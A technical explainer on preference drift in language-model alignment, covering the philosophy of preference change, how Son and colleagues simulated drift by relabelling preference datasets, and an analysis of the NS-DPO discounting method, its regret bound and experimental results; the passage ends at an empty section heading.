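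On this view, the same preference can have different standing depending on how a person came to hold it. Suppose two people come to prefer blunt medical advice to gentle advice. One has lived with an illness and thought about what helped. The other has spent months with a chatbot that was selling supplements and wore down her trust in tactful doctors. Only the second person has grounds for complaint about how her preference changed. One plausible test is whether the person could see what was happening and could have stopped it, but many cases fall in between. For example, a user may pick up a taste for bullet points from a year of daily chatbot use without being deceived or asked for permission.

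*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) starts from the causes of preference change. When people's preferences change because they learn a fact or think harder, a system can aim at their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew more. The office worker who found out that a chatbot had described a repealed policy fits this case well. But preferences can also drift, change through deliberate effort, or adapt to bad circumstances, as when someone with few options stops wanting what she can't have. The later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from obvious how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate change.

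Tomašev and colleagues cite another response from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. For the pair above, a weight on later preferences works like the probability w, so always giving A stays best until that weight reaches 0.75. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and that a person has a unity which a collection of moments lacks. Pettigrew's weights also differ from the discount that Son and colleagues apply to older training pairs, which treats old choices as weaker evidence of what people want now and gives past selves no claim of their own.

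A test of selectivity needs information beyond the preference labels, such as raters' written reasons, how long they had been working, or whether they had been using the model under test. If a year of reflection and a month of exhaustion changed the labels in exactly the same way, the preference pairs would be identical, and any method that used nothing else would produce the same model from both. Keswani and colleagues see the same weakness in methods that learn only from choices. In a simulation, the tester also decides which changes are illegitimate. A good score would show that the method can use the additional information, but the tester could still have misjudged which changes were illegitimate.

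### Preferences as stand-ins for norms and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. In their view, people's preferences derive from values and reasons, and the labels used in RLHF mostly aren't preferences. Raters judge how well a reply follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than reporting what they want for themselves, so their labels are evidence about a standard. The paper concludes that developers should align each system with standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

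The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and lets the person's values change in acceptable ways. This standard would help in Alice's case because her assistant would no longer have to choose between obeying her earlier self and her later self. It would need a rule for reversed instructions, perhaps to remind her of her earlier request and then respect her answer.

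The view also changes how to read a shift in labels. After a drug recall, raters may switch from answer A to answer B without changing what they count as helpful, and the model's answer should change too. Raters who have become careless could produce the same switch, but then the model should not change. RLHF does not distinguish between such cases. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that it treats all feedback alike, whether the feedback reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

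Negotiated standards can also go out of date, but people can revise them openly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, gives the example of Collective Constitutional AI, where the public deliberates on the written principles that guide a model and can revise them as preferences change.

Ghafouri and colleagues also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation to replace them. If the parties hold harmful values, the process of reaching agreement may itself legitimize those values. They want any agreement to meet a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accept that this would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. If they are right, a robust model should not follow a cruel preference, even one that a population reached freely and thoughtfully through a legitimate process.

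*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection to fixing a floor, or any other list of values. It argues that any static encoding of values will fit poorly with the circumstances that AI systems themselves create. Once millions of people write with AI, for instance, "honesty" raises a question about authorship that didn't exist when developers encoded the value. According to the paper, retraining on new preference data doesn't solve this, because the data are still framed in the old concepts.

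That last claim seems too strong. Raters who compare two answers today apply today's sense of "honest", even if their instructions haven't changed, so new labels should reflect at least part of the shift. The objection is stronger against tests that relabel old pairs, because preference drift, by definition, holds the question and both answers fixed. If neither answer in a pair from 2023 mentions who or what wrote the text, relabelling the pair can't show that people now want an answer that does.

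## How can preference drift be simulated from existing reward models and datasets?

Despite that limit, a tester who relabels old pairs knows exactly when preferences changed, on which pairs and in which direction. Son and colleagues built three datasets this way, and their method works with almost any collection of pairs and any two sources of preference that sometimes disagree.

### The recipe

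1. Collect prompts with two answers each. Discard the original labels, unless they will serve as one of the sources of preference.
2. Choose an old and a new source of preference. These can be two reward models, two scores from the same reward model, or two groups of people.
3. Set aside some prompts for testing. No prompt should appear in both the training and the test data, even with different answers.
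4. Have both sources judge every pair, and sort the pairs into those on which they agree and those on which they disagree.
5. Draw training pairs from the two piles in the proportions that give the desired flip share.
6. Give each training pair a random time step from 1 to 100. The present, T, is step 101.
7. Choose a schedule: either a change point at which the new source takes over, or a period during which preferences move gradually from one source to the other.
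8. Label each training pair as the schedule requires for its time step, and label every test pair with the new source.

A time step could stand for a day or a month. Assigning the steps at random keeps the mix of topics and answers the same throughout, so only the labels change.

A high flip share requires a large pool of candidate pairs. If the two sources disagree on a proportion d of the pool, a training set of N pairs with flip share ρ needs at least ρN/d candidates whenever ρ is larger than d. For example, if two reward models disagree on 30% of pairs and the tester wants 10,000 training pairs, a flip share of 0.5 requires about 16,700 candidates, 0.9 requires 30,000, and 1.0 requires about 33,300. Selecting for disagreement also makes the training set less typical of the pool, since two reward models probably disagree most on close calls.

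Labeling the data before the change point with a second reward model is much closer to using stale human labels than reversing a random share of one reward model's labels, though random reversal is easier. The second reward model has consistent preferences, such as scoring longer answers higher, which the fine-tuned model can learn and apply to new prompts. Random reversals follow no pattern, so a model trained on them could not learn an old preference that carries over to new prompts. The exception is a flip share of 1.0, where the old preferences are the exact opposite of the new ones.

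In the datasets labelled by reward models, each training pair gets one time step and therefore one label, so the fine-tuned model has to learn the change in preferences from similar pairs at other time steps.

### Countries in place of dates

Son and colleagues simulated preference drift in their first dataset by treating opinion in one country as the old preferences and opinion in another as the new ones. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions about global issues that gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The old preferences are always those of the United States, and the new ones are those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, which makes three versions of the dataset.

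Fine-tuning needs pairs, but survey respondents choose from a whole list. Son and colleagues take every possible pair of options from each question, so that a question with four options yields six pairs. They then assume that people choose according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Under this model, an option's share is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the score is the logarithm of the share plus a constant. The constant cancels when two scores are subtracted, leaving

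P(A preferred to B) = σ(ln s_A − ln s_B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the shares of respondents who chose A and B.

Take a question on which 60% of Americans choose A, 20% choose B and the rest choose something else. In the second country, 30% choose A and 50% choose B. The pair probabilities are

United States: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

second country: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

halfway between them: (0.75 + 0.375) / 2 = 0.5625

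A simulated rater therefore prefers A three times out of four at the start and three times out of eight at the end. A loses its majority two-thirds of the way through the transition, so most labels still favour A at the halfway point.

The conversion relies on Plackett-Luce's assumption that removing the other options would leave the ratio of A to B unchanged. A tester can't check this with the survey, because nobody was asked to choose between A and B alone. If the third option in this example were a milder version of A, the 20% of Americans who chose it might all pick A when offered only A and B, and the true probability would be 0.8. A tester also has to drop any option that nobody chose or give it a small positive share, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

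To ensure a noticeable change in preferences, Son and colleagues kept responses whose probabilities differ by at least 0.2 between the two countries. It is not entirely clear from the description whether these are the shares of single options or the pair probabilities, but the example passes either way, with differences of 0.3 and 0.375. This kind of filter controls the size of the change but not the flip share. A pair that goes from 0.9 to 0.7 passes even though most people still prefer A, while one that goes from 0.55 to 0.45 fails even though the majority reverses.

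After filtering, Son and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs and spread them over the time steps. The appendix to their paper gives this schedule:

- In roughly the first third of the steps, they draw labels from the American probabilities.
- In the middle third, they draw labels from probabilities that move in a straight line from the American values to those of the second country.
- In the last third, they draw labels from the second country's probabilities.

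The main text describes the schedule more simply, as a linear interpolation from one country at the first step to the other at the last, which read literally would be a single slope across all 100 steps. Both schedules have the same overall average, so an undated Bradley-Terry model would fit 0.5625 to the worked example under either, but the three-part schedule gives more evidence of current opinion. In the last third of its steps, A is preferred in 37.5% of labels, which is the current figure, whereas under the single slope it would be preferred in about 44%, because opinion would still be moving. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the appendix, since the single slope would make it harder for any method to find the current preference.

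If the test labels are also drawn at random, even a model that predicts the true probabilities exactly will match only 62.5% of the labels in the worked example, by always choosing B. Reward accuracy on this dataset should therefore be compared with a ceiling well below 100%, which the tester can calculate by averaging the larger of p and 1 − p over the test pairs. If the tester instead labels each test pair with its majority preference, the ceiling is 100%.

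One survey question produces several pairs, so training and test data have to be split by question, as Son and colleagues did. Otherwise, the training data will include test questions. The prompts also shouldn't name the country. If they did, a model could learn American and German opinion as two separate facts, with no conflict to resolve.

The dataset imitates a gradual change in public opinion, which Son and colleagues suggest could come from demographic shifts or a series of external events. Using countries in place of dates makes some sense for training methods. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) treats regional differences and evolving cultural trends as examples of the same problem, a gap between the preferences in the training data and those of the model's users. But the difference between American and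 Japanese opinion doesn't show how far American opinion will move in ten years.

### One reward model replaces another

In the second dataset, preferences change abruptly, and the tester directly controls the flip share. The prompts and answers come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from various language models. Son and colleagues used a version with two answers per prompt and replaced its labels with those of two reward models. The old preferences come from PairRM, a small reward model from 2023 that compares the two answers directly. The new ones come from ArmoRM, a larger model from 2024 that scores each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and safety, then combines these into an overall score.

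Every pair gets PairRM's label before the change point and ArmoRM's label from then on. Son and colleagues placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81 and set the share of pairs whose labels flip to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 or 1.0, giving 15 combinations. Each combination uses 10,000 pairs for training and 500 for testing.

The two settings together determine how much of the training data is out of date. With pairs spread evenly over 100 steps, the expected share of training labels that contradict the new preferences is

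ρ × (t_cp − 1) / 100

where t_cp is the change point.

| Flip share | Change at step 51 | Change at step 66 | Change at step 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 59% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 48% | 62% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 65% | 80% |

When the change comes at step 51, stale labels never outnumber current ones. When it comes at step 81, stale labels outnumber current ones at every flip share except the lowest, and only about 2,000 of the 10,000 training pairs carry a label from ArmoRM. Moving the change point later therefore both adds stale labels and removes current ones. A tester can separate these effects by holding the number of current labels fixed, for instance at 2,000, and varying only the number of old ones.

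The overall share of contradictory labels doesn't fully describe the problem. A flip share of 0.5 with a change at step 81 makes 40% of the labels contradictory, and so does a flip share of 0.8 with a change at step 51. But the model has 2,000 labels from the new source to learn from in the first case and 5,000 in the second. A method that uses dates should do better in the second case, while a method that ignores them has to handle about the same proportion of contradictions in both.

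The flip share of the test set also matters, because it determines the score of a model that keeps the old preferences. A model that has learned those preferences perfectly will be right on the test pairs where the two sources agree and wrong on the rest, so its reward accuracy will be 1 minus the flip share of the test set. If the test set is built like a training set with a flip share of 0.9, the model scores 10%. If the test pairs are an ordinary sample on which the sources disagree 30% of the time, the same model scores 70%. The paper defines the flip share as a percentage of the training pairs, so anyone repeating the experiment should also choose and report a value for the test set. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that flip and pairs that don't is better still, because it shows whether a low score comes from old preferences or from poor learning in general.

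With 500 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy near 50% is about ±4 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs, it narrows to about ±2 points. Testing on more pairs is cheap here because the labels come from a reward model rather than paid raters.

This dataset imitates a sudden switch from one standard to another. The closest real case may be a developer who labels data with an AI model, then switches to a newer model but keeps the old labels. New instructions for human raters would also produce a clean break between two batches. A drug recall fits less well because it would reverse preferences on only one topic, whereas PairRM and ArmoRM can disagree about anything. The tester could imitate a recall by restricting the flipped pairs to a single topic.

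### From helpfulness to safety

In the third dataset, preferences change in an easily interpreted way, from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety. Son and colleagues took prompts from the harmless-base part of HH-RLHF, where many prompts ask for something dangerous or offensive. They used ArmoRM's helpfulness score to label the old preferences and its separate safety score to label the new ones. The dataset has 15,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

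They give the example of a question about the best way to rob a store, on which the two scores conflict. A workable plan would help the person asking, but a refusal would be safe. However, when Son and colleagues compared the labels from ArmoRM's various scores on this dataset, safety and helpfulness were among the more closely correlated, while coherence was uncorrelated with the others. Two uncorrelated scores would disagree on about half of all pairs. Helpfulness and safety disagree less often, so the tester must discard many of the pairs on which they agree to reach the flip shares of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 that Son and colleagues used in their tests with a change point.

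This construction imitates a change in priorities, such as a developer deciding after a scandal that its chatbot should refuse more requests. Using two scores from one model avoids some accidental differences between PairRM and ArmoRM, such as size and training data, but not all of them, because a score labelled "helpfulness" may also respond to length or tone. In *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) say that little is understood about the mechanisms inside reward models that produce these two objectives and the conflicts between them.

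Son and colleagues also made a gradual version. Call the helpfulness score r₀ and the safety score r₁. Labels follow r₀ before step 33 and r₁ from step 66, and in between they follow a weighted sum of the two. For a gradual move to safety, the weights should be

r(x, a, t) = (1 − w) r₀(x, a) + w r₁(x, a), with w = (t − 33) / 33

so that w rises from 0 at step 33 to nearly 1 at step 65. The version of the paper dated May 2025 prints the weights the other way round. In that formula, labels jump from pure helpfulness to pure safety at step 33, drift back almost all the way to helpfulness by step 65, and jump to safety again at step 66.

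A single pair shows the difference. Suppose the plan for robbing a store beats the refusal by 0.3 on helpfulness and loses to it by 0.7 on safety. The refusal wins once

0.7w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means once w exceeds 0.3. With the weights in the right order, a copy of this pair would get a label favouring the plan at every step up to 42 and a label favouring the refusal from step 43. With the weights as printed, the label would favour the refusal from step 33, the plan from step 57 and the refusal again from step 66.

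The formula is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text calls the change gradual and the paper's other two gradual schedules both run in the expected direction. Son and colleagues presented the work at ICML in July 2025 and have put their code online. A tester reproducing the published gradual results should take the schedule from the code. The printed and expected schedules contain nearly the same overall mix of helpfulness and safety labels, so a method that ignores dates would perform almost the same on either. A method that gives recent pairs more weight would do somewhat worse on the printed schedule, because the labels just before step 66 would be among the most outdated in the dataset.

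### What "gradual" means for a single pair

In the survey dataset, every pair's probability moves at the same time. When two scores are blended and the higher-scoring answer always gets the label, each pair switches abruptly, but different pairs switch at different steps, so the change looks gradual only across the dataset as a whole. For example, a pair with a helpfulness gap of 0.3 and an opposite safety gap of 0.1 would switch at w = 0.75, or step 58, about 15 steps after the pair about robbing a store.

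The two methods also correspond to different explanations of why preferences change. A probability 40% of the way from the American value to the German one is what a tester would get by drawing 60% of raters from the United States and 40% from Germany, with no rater changing their mind. A blended score is more like a single rater who slowly comes to care more about safety. To simulate a changing mix of raters with reward models, a tester can keep the two sources separate and label each pair using the new source with probability w and the old one otherwise. At the halfway point, pairs on which the sources disagree would then get the new source's label half the time, however large the gaps between the scores.

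Blending requires the two scores to be on comparable scales. If helpfulness scores vary five times as much as safety scores, helpfulness will decide most labels until late in the transition, and an evenly spaced schedule will produce a late, steep change in the labels. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across the dataset before blending reduces the problem. Plotting the share of labels that have flipped at each step shows the drift the model will actually be exposed to.

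Labels near the middle also need some caution because, as *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) illustrates, a linear combination of ratings can give two very different answers the same total. At the halfway point, an answer rated 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety ties with one rated 0.2 and 0.8. Small errors in the reward model then determine the label, so the label is not evidence of a firm preference for either answer. The tester can drop pairs whose blended scores are nearly equal or, as in the survey dataset, draw the label at random with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores.

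Son and colleagues used a third type of gradual change in a small mathematical simulation without a language model. Each prompt and answer is represented by eight numbers, called features, and the answer's score is their weighted sum. For the first 33 of 100 steps, the weights are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), so only every other feature counts. They then turn gradually until, from step 67, they are (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and only the remaining features count. During the transition, each pair of weights is

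(cos φ, sin φ), with φ = ((t − 33) / 33) × (π / 2)

There are 20 training pairs per step and 100 test pairs at step 101.

The cosine and sine keep the overall strength of the preferences constant. Halfway through, each weight is about 0.71. A linear blend of the same two sets of weights would put each at 0.5, making the weight vector about 30% shorter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a shorter vector means smaller score gaps and labels that are closer to random, so a linear blend tends to add noise in the middle of the transition. The rotating version lets a tester study the direction of a change separately from its noise. With reward models, multiplying the blended score by a suitable factor at each step has a similar effect if labels are drawn at random, but it changes nothing if the higher-scoring response always wins.

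### Generated users and dated records

Relabelling simulates drift in a population, but drift can also be simulated in individual users. A language model writes months of conversations for a fictional person, including an event that changes her preferences, such as becoming a vegetarian or starting a job that leaves her no time for long answers. HorizonBench is a benchmark of this general kind. The tester knows the user's preferences at every date, as in a relabelled dataset, and also knows the reason for each change, which reward-model labels can't provide.

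The user's history usually reaches the model as text in the prompt, so a test of this kind mostly measures whether a model can infer current preferences from what it has just read. It barely measures how stale labels affect a model's weights during fine-tuning. Turning the conversations of many invented users into dated preference pairs could make that possible. The changes would still reflect how the model that wrote the conversations imagines people change, which may be tidier than reality. For example, real users may start ignoring steak recipes without mentioning a new diet, which invented users tend to mention.

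Dated records of real choices, by contrast, capture changes that come from people. One example is the votes that a website collects over years as visitors compare chatbot answers. But the visitors, prompts and chatbots all change along with the votes, and researchers can't set the flip share to 0.9 to see what happens. Few pairs get votes at more than one date, so there is usually no direct way to tell which majorities reversed. Asking new people to judge old pairs, as in Wu's swap experiment, avoids some of these problems because the prompts and answers stay fixed, but the raters may still differ.

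| Approach | Origin of the change | Is the true change known? | Can the tester vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled pairs | Differences between two reward models or groups | Yes | Yes |
| Generated users | A scripted event | Yes, with its reason | Yes |
| Dated records | Real people, along with changes in users and prompts | No | No |
| Old pairs with new human labels | Real people, possibly different ones | Partly | No |

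A tester could also combine real records with the recipe by training one reward model on votes from an early period and another on votes from a late one, then using them as the old and new sources. The direction of the drift would then come from real votes, while the tester would still control the schedule and the flip share. Some of the disagreement between the two models would be accidental, because models trained on different samples from the same month would also disagree on some pairs. The tester can estimate that background rate by training a second reward model on another sample from the early period and measuring how often the two early models disagree. If the early and late models disagree on 20% of pairs and the two early models disagree on 18%, most of the simulated drift would be training noise.

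## What happens when a model is trained on a mix of old and new preferences?

A language model fine-tuned on preference pairs without dates tends to learn whichever preferences supplied most of the labels, even if people have since abandoned them. Plain DPO did this on Son and colleagues' relabelled datasets when most preferences flipped and the change came late in the data. Their alternative, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), gives older pairs less weight and did much better in those conditions. All their language-model results come from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

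### Weighting pairs by age

NS-DPO keeps the DPO loss and multiplies it, for a pair from time step t, by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With 100 training steps and the present at T = 101, a pair from step 100 gets a weight of 1 and a pair from step 99 gets a weight of γ. At γ = 0.95 the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, so a pair from step 1 counts for only 0.006. At γ = 1 every pair counts equally and the method is plain DPO again.

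NS-DPO fits only the score for time T and treats older choices as weaker evidence about that score, so it doesn't estimate how or when preferences changed.

Suppose that developers gathered pairs evenly over the 100 steps and that preferences changed at step 81. The new labels make up 20% of the data, but their share of the total weight is

(1 − γ^20) / (1 − γ^100) = (1 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.006) ≈ 64.5%

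The table gives the same calculation for other change points and discount factors. Its last row shows the effective size of the weighted data, which is the share of the pairs that would give an equally precise average if each had full weight.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on new labels, change at step 51 (50% of pairs) | 62% | 93% | 99% |
| Change at step 66 (35% of pairs) | 47% | 84% | 97% |
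| Change at step 81 (20% of pairs) | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| Change at step 91 (10% of pairs) | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| Effective size of the whole dataset | 92% | 39% | 19% |

A lower γ puts more weight on new labels but leaves less data to learn from. At 0.95, 10,000 pairs are worth about 3,900.

The fit can still rank the answers wrongly when the new labels carry most of the weight. In the earlier example, the share of people preferring answer A to answer B fell from 80% to 40%, and the undated fit was 60%. With a change at step 51 and γ at 0.95, the fit is 0.93 × 0.4 + 0.07 × 0.8, or about 43%, which correctly puts B first. With the same γ and a change at step 81, the fit is 54%, which incorrectly keeps A first. B comes first only if the old labels carry less than a quarter of the weight, which for a change at step 81 requires a γ of about 0.93 or lower.

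The discount also shrinks the large updates that contradictory old pairs cause. Suppose the model's implicit reward is already 2 higher for the newly preferred answer than for the other. A current pair that agrees with this ranking then produces an update of size σ(−2), or 0.12, while an undiscounted pair that contradicts it produces one of 0.88. With γ at 0.95, the update from a contradictory pair shrinks to 0.07 if the pair is from step 50, but only to 0.32 if it is from step 80, which is still larger than the update from the agreeing pair.

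The weight depends only on a pair's age, not on whether the preference behind it has changed. If a developer collected all its examples about medical emergencies in the first 20 steps, they would make up a fifth of the data but carry about 1% of the weight, even if nobody's views on emergencies had changed. The length of a time step also matters, because a half-life of 13.5 steps is about two weeks if a step is a day and more than a year if it is a month.

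### What the regret bound says

Son and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simpler class of policies than language models. Each prompt and answer has a list of d features, φ(x, a), and the policy gives the answer a probability proportional to

exp(φ(x, a) · θ)

where θ is a list of d weights. The best weights for step t are θ*_t, so a change in preferences moves θ*_t. The theorem limits the total distance moved to a variation budget, B_T:

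‖θ*_2 − θ*_1‖ + ‖θ*_3 − θ*_2‖ + … + ‖θ*_T − θ*_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

It also requires some data at every time step, and a reference model whose answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.

The fitted weights can miss θ*_T for two reasons. Learning error arises because the data are finite and people's choices partly random, so it would exist without drift. Tracking error arises because people made the older choices when the best weights were different. With n pairs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the total is

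√(d/n) + √(d/n) × B_T / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2))

The learning error comes first and the tracking error second. As γ approaches 1, the tracking error grows, because old pairs keep nearly all their weight. To turn the total into a bound on regret, the reward lost at time T compared with the best policy, the proof multiplies it by a factor that grows like √(T(1 − γ)). That factor penalises a low γ, which leaves little data in use. Son and colleagues set

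γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2)

and get a regret of at most the order of

d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

Standard methods for fixed datasets without drift achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes four times as much data at that rate and sixteen times as much at n^(−1/4). The slower rate makes sense because a discount of γ effectively uses only roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ set by the formula, that number grows with the square root of T, so a dataset that covers four times as long a period supplies only about twice as much usable data.

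The rate matches an earlier result for DPO when a known share of the labels is wrong, but it is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate the paper gives for standard methods. The paper's conclusion, however, describes the rate as matching that of other stationary approaches.

The theorem in the May 2025 version has a more serious problem, which is that it can't hold for every kind of drift it allows. Suppose preferences stay fixed throughout the training data and then reverse between step T − 1 and step T. The variation budget permits this because it limits only the total movement. The training data then contains no information about the new preferences, so the regret stays large however much data there is, yet the bound falls toward zero as n grows. The proof averages the movement over all time steps, which is valid if preferences move at an even pace but not if the movement is concentrated at the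 end. The theorem is therefore better evidence about slow, steady drift than about the late, sudden changes in the language-model experiments.

The formula for γ also requires B_T, which the theorem treats as known. The abstract of the ICML version by Son and colleagues describes a setting where "the exact nature of the preference drift is not known". The timing and direction of the change can be unknown, but a developer would still need a figure for its size to use the formula. In duelling bandits, a related problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins, some methods don't require the amount of change in advance. However, those algorithms can keep requesting new comparisons, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

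### Discount or sliding window?

In the eight-feature simulation, the tester does know B_T. The eight weights form four pairs, each of which turns through a quarter of a circle. The whole list of weights is a vector of length 2, so its tip travels 2 × π/2, or about 3.14. With d = 8 and T = 101, the formula gives

γ = 1 − √(3.14 / (8 × 101)) ≈ 0.94

Son and colleagues report in an appendix that reward accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ they tried from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the formula's value. (The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9, but its runs stopped at 0.9.) Above 0.97, the results began to resemble those of plain DPO, which performed worst. Lower values of γ reached about the same accuracy but took more training steps, because fewer pairs had much influence.

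They also tested a sliding window, which trains only on the most recent w steps. The best window was 33 steps, almost exactly the length of the final stretch in which the simulated preferences stayed constant. Wider windows included conflicting labels and did worse. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy to the best one, but more slowly. The method works, but a developer who doesn't know when preferences settled could easily choose too wide a window.

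NS-DPO reached the same final accuracy as the best window in fewer training steps. Son and colleagues attribute this to the older pairs, which NS-DPO keeps at a lower weight instead of discarding. That explanation is weak for the oldest pairs here. They contain nothing useful about the final preferences, because every feature that matters at the end has a true weight of zero in the first 33 time steps. Pairs from the transition could help a little. In ordinary data, where many old preferences still hold, keeping old pairs should help more.

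The windowed method, which trains only on recent pairs, appears only in the simulation. The experiments therefore don't show whether NS-DPO beats this simplest remedy on the language-model datasets. After a change at step 81, a window of 20 steps would leave 2,000 pairs, all with current labels. NS-DPO would use all 10,000 pairs but leave about a third of the weight on the old source. The window might do better than NS-DPO if most preferences had flipped, and worse if most hadn't.

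The formula is also hard to apply to a language model. The last layer of a model of this size has about 4,000 features. With d = 4,000 and the same budget as in the simulation, the formula gives a γ of 0.997. The new labels after a change at step 81 would then carry only about 22% of the weight, so the result would be close to plain DPO. The true budget would presumably be different for a language model, but there is no obvious way to measure it. Son and colleagues instead set γ to 0.95 for the survey data and for UltraFeedback.

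A more practical approach would be to hold back the newest pairs, train with several values of γ, and keep the value whose model best predicts the held-back labels. The developer would need to know the pairs' dates but not when preferences changed. However, this would leave fewer of the already scarce current labels for training. If preferences changed at step 81, holding back the last five steps would remove a quarter of those labels. The developer could add the held-back pairs to a final training run after choosing γ.

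### Gradual change and dated prompts

Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with three methods that give old and new pairs equal weight, using the survey data in which preferences change from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The three methods were plain DPO; IPO, a variant that trains the gap between the two answers toward a fixed target instead of letting it keep growing; and tDPO, their name for DPO with the time step in the prompt.

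Methods that ignored dates scored around 55%, while NS-DPO scored above 60% in all three versions of the dataset. The reported gap was nearly 10 percentage points. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

Scores in the low 60s may be closer to the best possible score than they look. In the earlier survey example, no model can be expected to score above 62.5%, because the test labels are drawn randomly. Plain DPO ranks A first and agrees with 37.5% of the new labels. NS-DPO with γ at 0.95 estimates that about 40% prefer A, so it ranks B first and scores 62.5%. Without the average maximum score over the test pairs, a reader can't tell whether NS-DPO learned the new opinions almost perfectly or only partly.

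The dated prompts didn't help, even though in principle they let the model learn one rule for early steps and another for late ones. The loss still counts every pair equally, and the model has to work out how the step number matters from the labels alone. It then has to extend the pattern to step 101, which never occurs in training. A step number also has no connection to anything the model learned before fine-tuning.

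Real dates might work better than simulated time steps. In a plain-language summary for the conference, Son and colleagues give the example of asking how good language models are at solving maths problems, a question that would have had quite different answers in 2020 and 2025. A model trained on text from both years already has some information about what each date implies for that question. It has no such information about simulated time steps, so the result for tDPO is weak evidence against adding calendar dates to prompts. Real dates would matter most for preferences that depend on facts, and probably less for changes of taste.

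### Sudden changes and the 50% line

The UltraFeedback experiments varied the share of labels that flipped and the point at which preferences changed, while keeping γ at 0.95. As more labels flipped, plain DPO increasingly failed to learn the new reward model's preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, including when every label flipped and 80% of the training labels were out of date.

When every training and test label flips, a model that learned only the old preferences would score 0%, and a model that learned only the new ones would score 100%. A score above 50%, which is also the score for guessing, therefore means that the new labels influenced the ranking more than the old ones did.

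The weights explain how this can happen when old labels are four times as common as new ones. For a typical pair, the loss is lowest when the model's probability of preferring the new winner equals the new labels' share of the total weight. After a change at step 81, that share is 20% for plain DPO, so the model still prefers the old winner. For NS-DPO it is 64.5%, which gives the new winner an implicit-reward lead of about 0.6. Training on current labels alone would push that lead much higher, so the old data weaken the preference NS-DPO learns even when it ranks the pair correctly. Reward accuracy doesn't measure this effect.

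A score of 50% is much less impressive when a smaller share of the labels flips. If half of the test labels flip, for example, a model that has learned only the old preferences already scores 50%.

Sampling error also makes scores near 50% harder to interpret. With only 500 test pairs, a score of 52% would not establish that a model does better than chance. Scoring above 50% is a low standard for a method meant to follow current preferences, even if plain DPO fails to meet it.

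The difference between NS-DPO and the methods that ignore dates reached 20 percentage points when a large share of preferences flipped and the change came late. IPO failed in the same way as plain DPO, as one would expect, because changing the target for each pair doesn't help if most pairs record the old preference.

Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO only matched plain DPO at flip shares of 0.7 or less. This is easy to explain when preferences change at step 51, because at most 35% of the training labels contradict the new preferences, so plain DPO can learn them without using dates. When the change comes at step 81, the figure at a flip share of 0.7 is 56%, and four in five labels on the pairs that flip are stale. It would be surprising if the two methods performed equally well there, yet the paper's statement isn't limited to particular change points. The statement is also hard to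 reconcile with the results on the helpfulness and safety data, where NS-DPO consistently beat both methods that don't use dates at a flip share of 0.7.

### When the method knows the change point

On the helpfulness and safety data, NS-DPO's advantage grew as the change point moved closer to the present, at flip shares of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These results are less useful as a guide to practice, because Son and colleagues set the discount from the true change point:

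γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp)

If the logarithm is natural, this gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for a change at step 81. In both cases the new labels carry more than 99% of the weight, so NS-DPO is nearly the same as discarding all the old data. That is sensible if most preferences have flipped and the date of the change is known. Plain DPO and IPO did not use this information, so part of the gap in these experiments comes from the tester's knowledge of the change.

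Developers sometimes know the date of a change. A company that changed its labelling instructions on a particular day could use the formula or drop the earlier labels on the affected topics. Shifts in public opinion usually have no such date. The UltraFeedback experiments are more relevant to that case because they used one γ for all three change points, although that value, 0.95, happens to give the new labels most of the weight at each of them. A change at step 91 would be a harder test, since the new labels would carry only 40% of the weight. At a flip share of 1.0, a model that fitted the weighted labels would then rank most pairs by the old preferences.

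Son and colleagues also tested a gradual shift from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO beat plain DPO by over 10 percentage points. Its accuracy depended on γ, but both values they tried beat plain DPO. Because of the likely misprint in the published schedule, it is hard to tell exactly how the preferences changed in this test.

### The cost when nothing has changed

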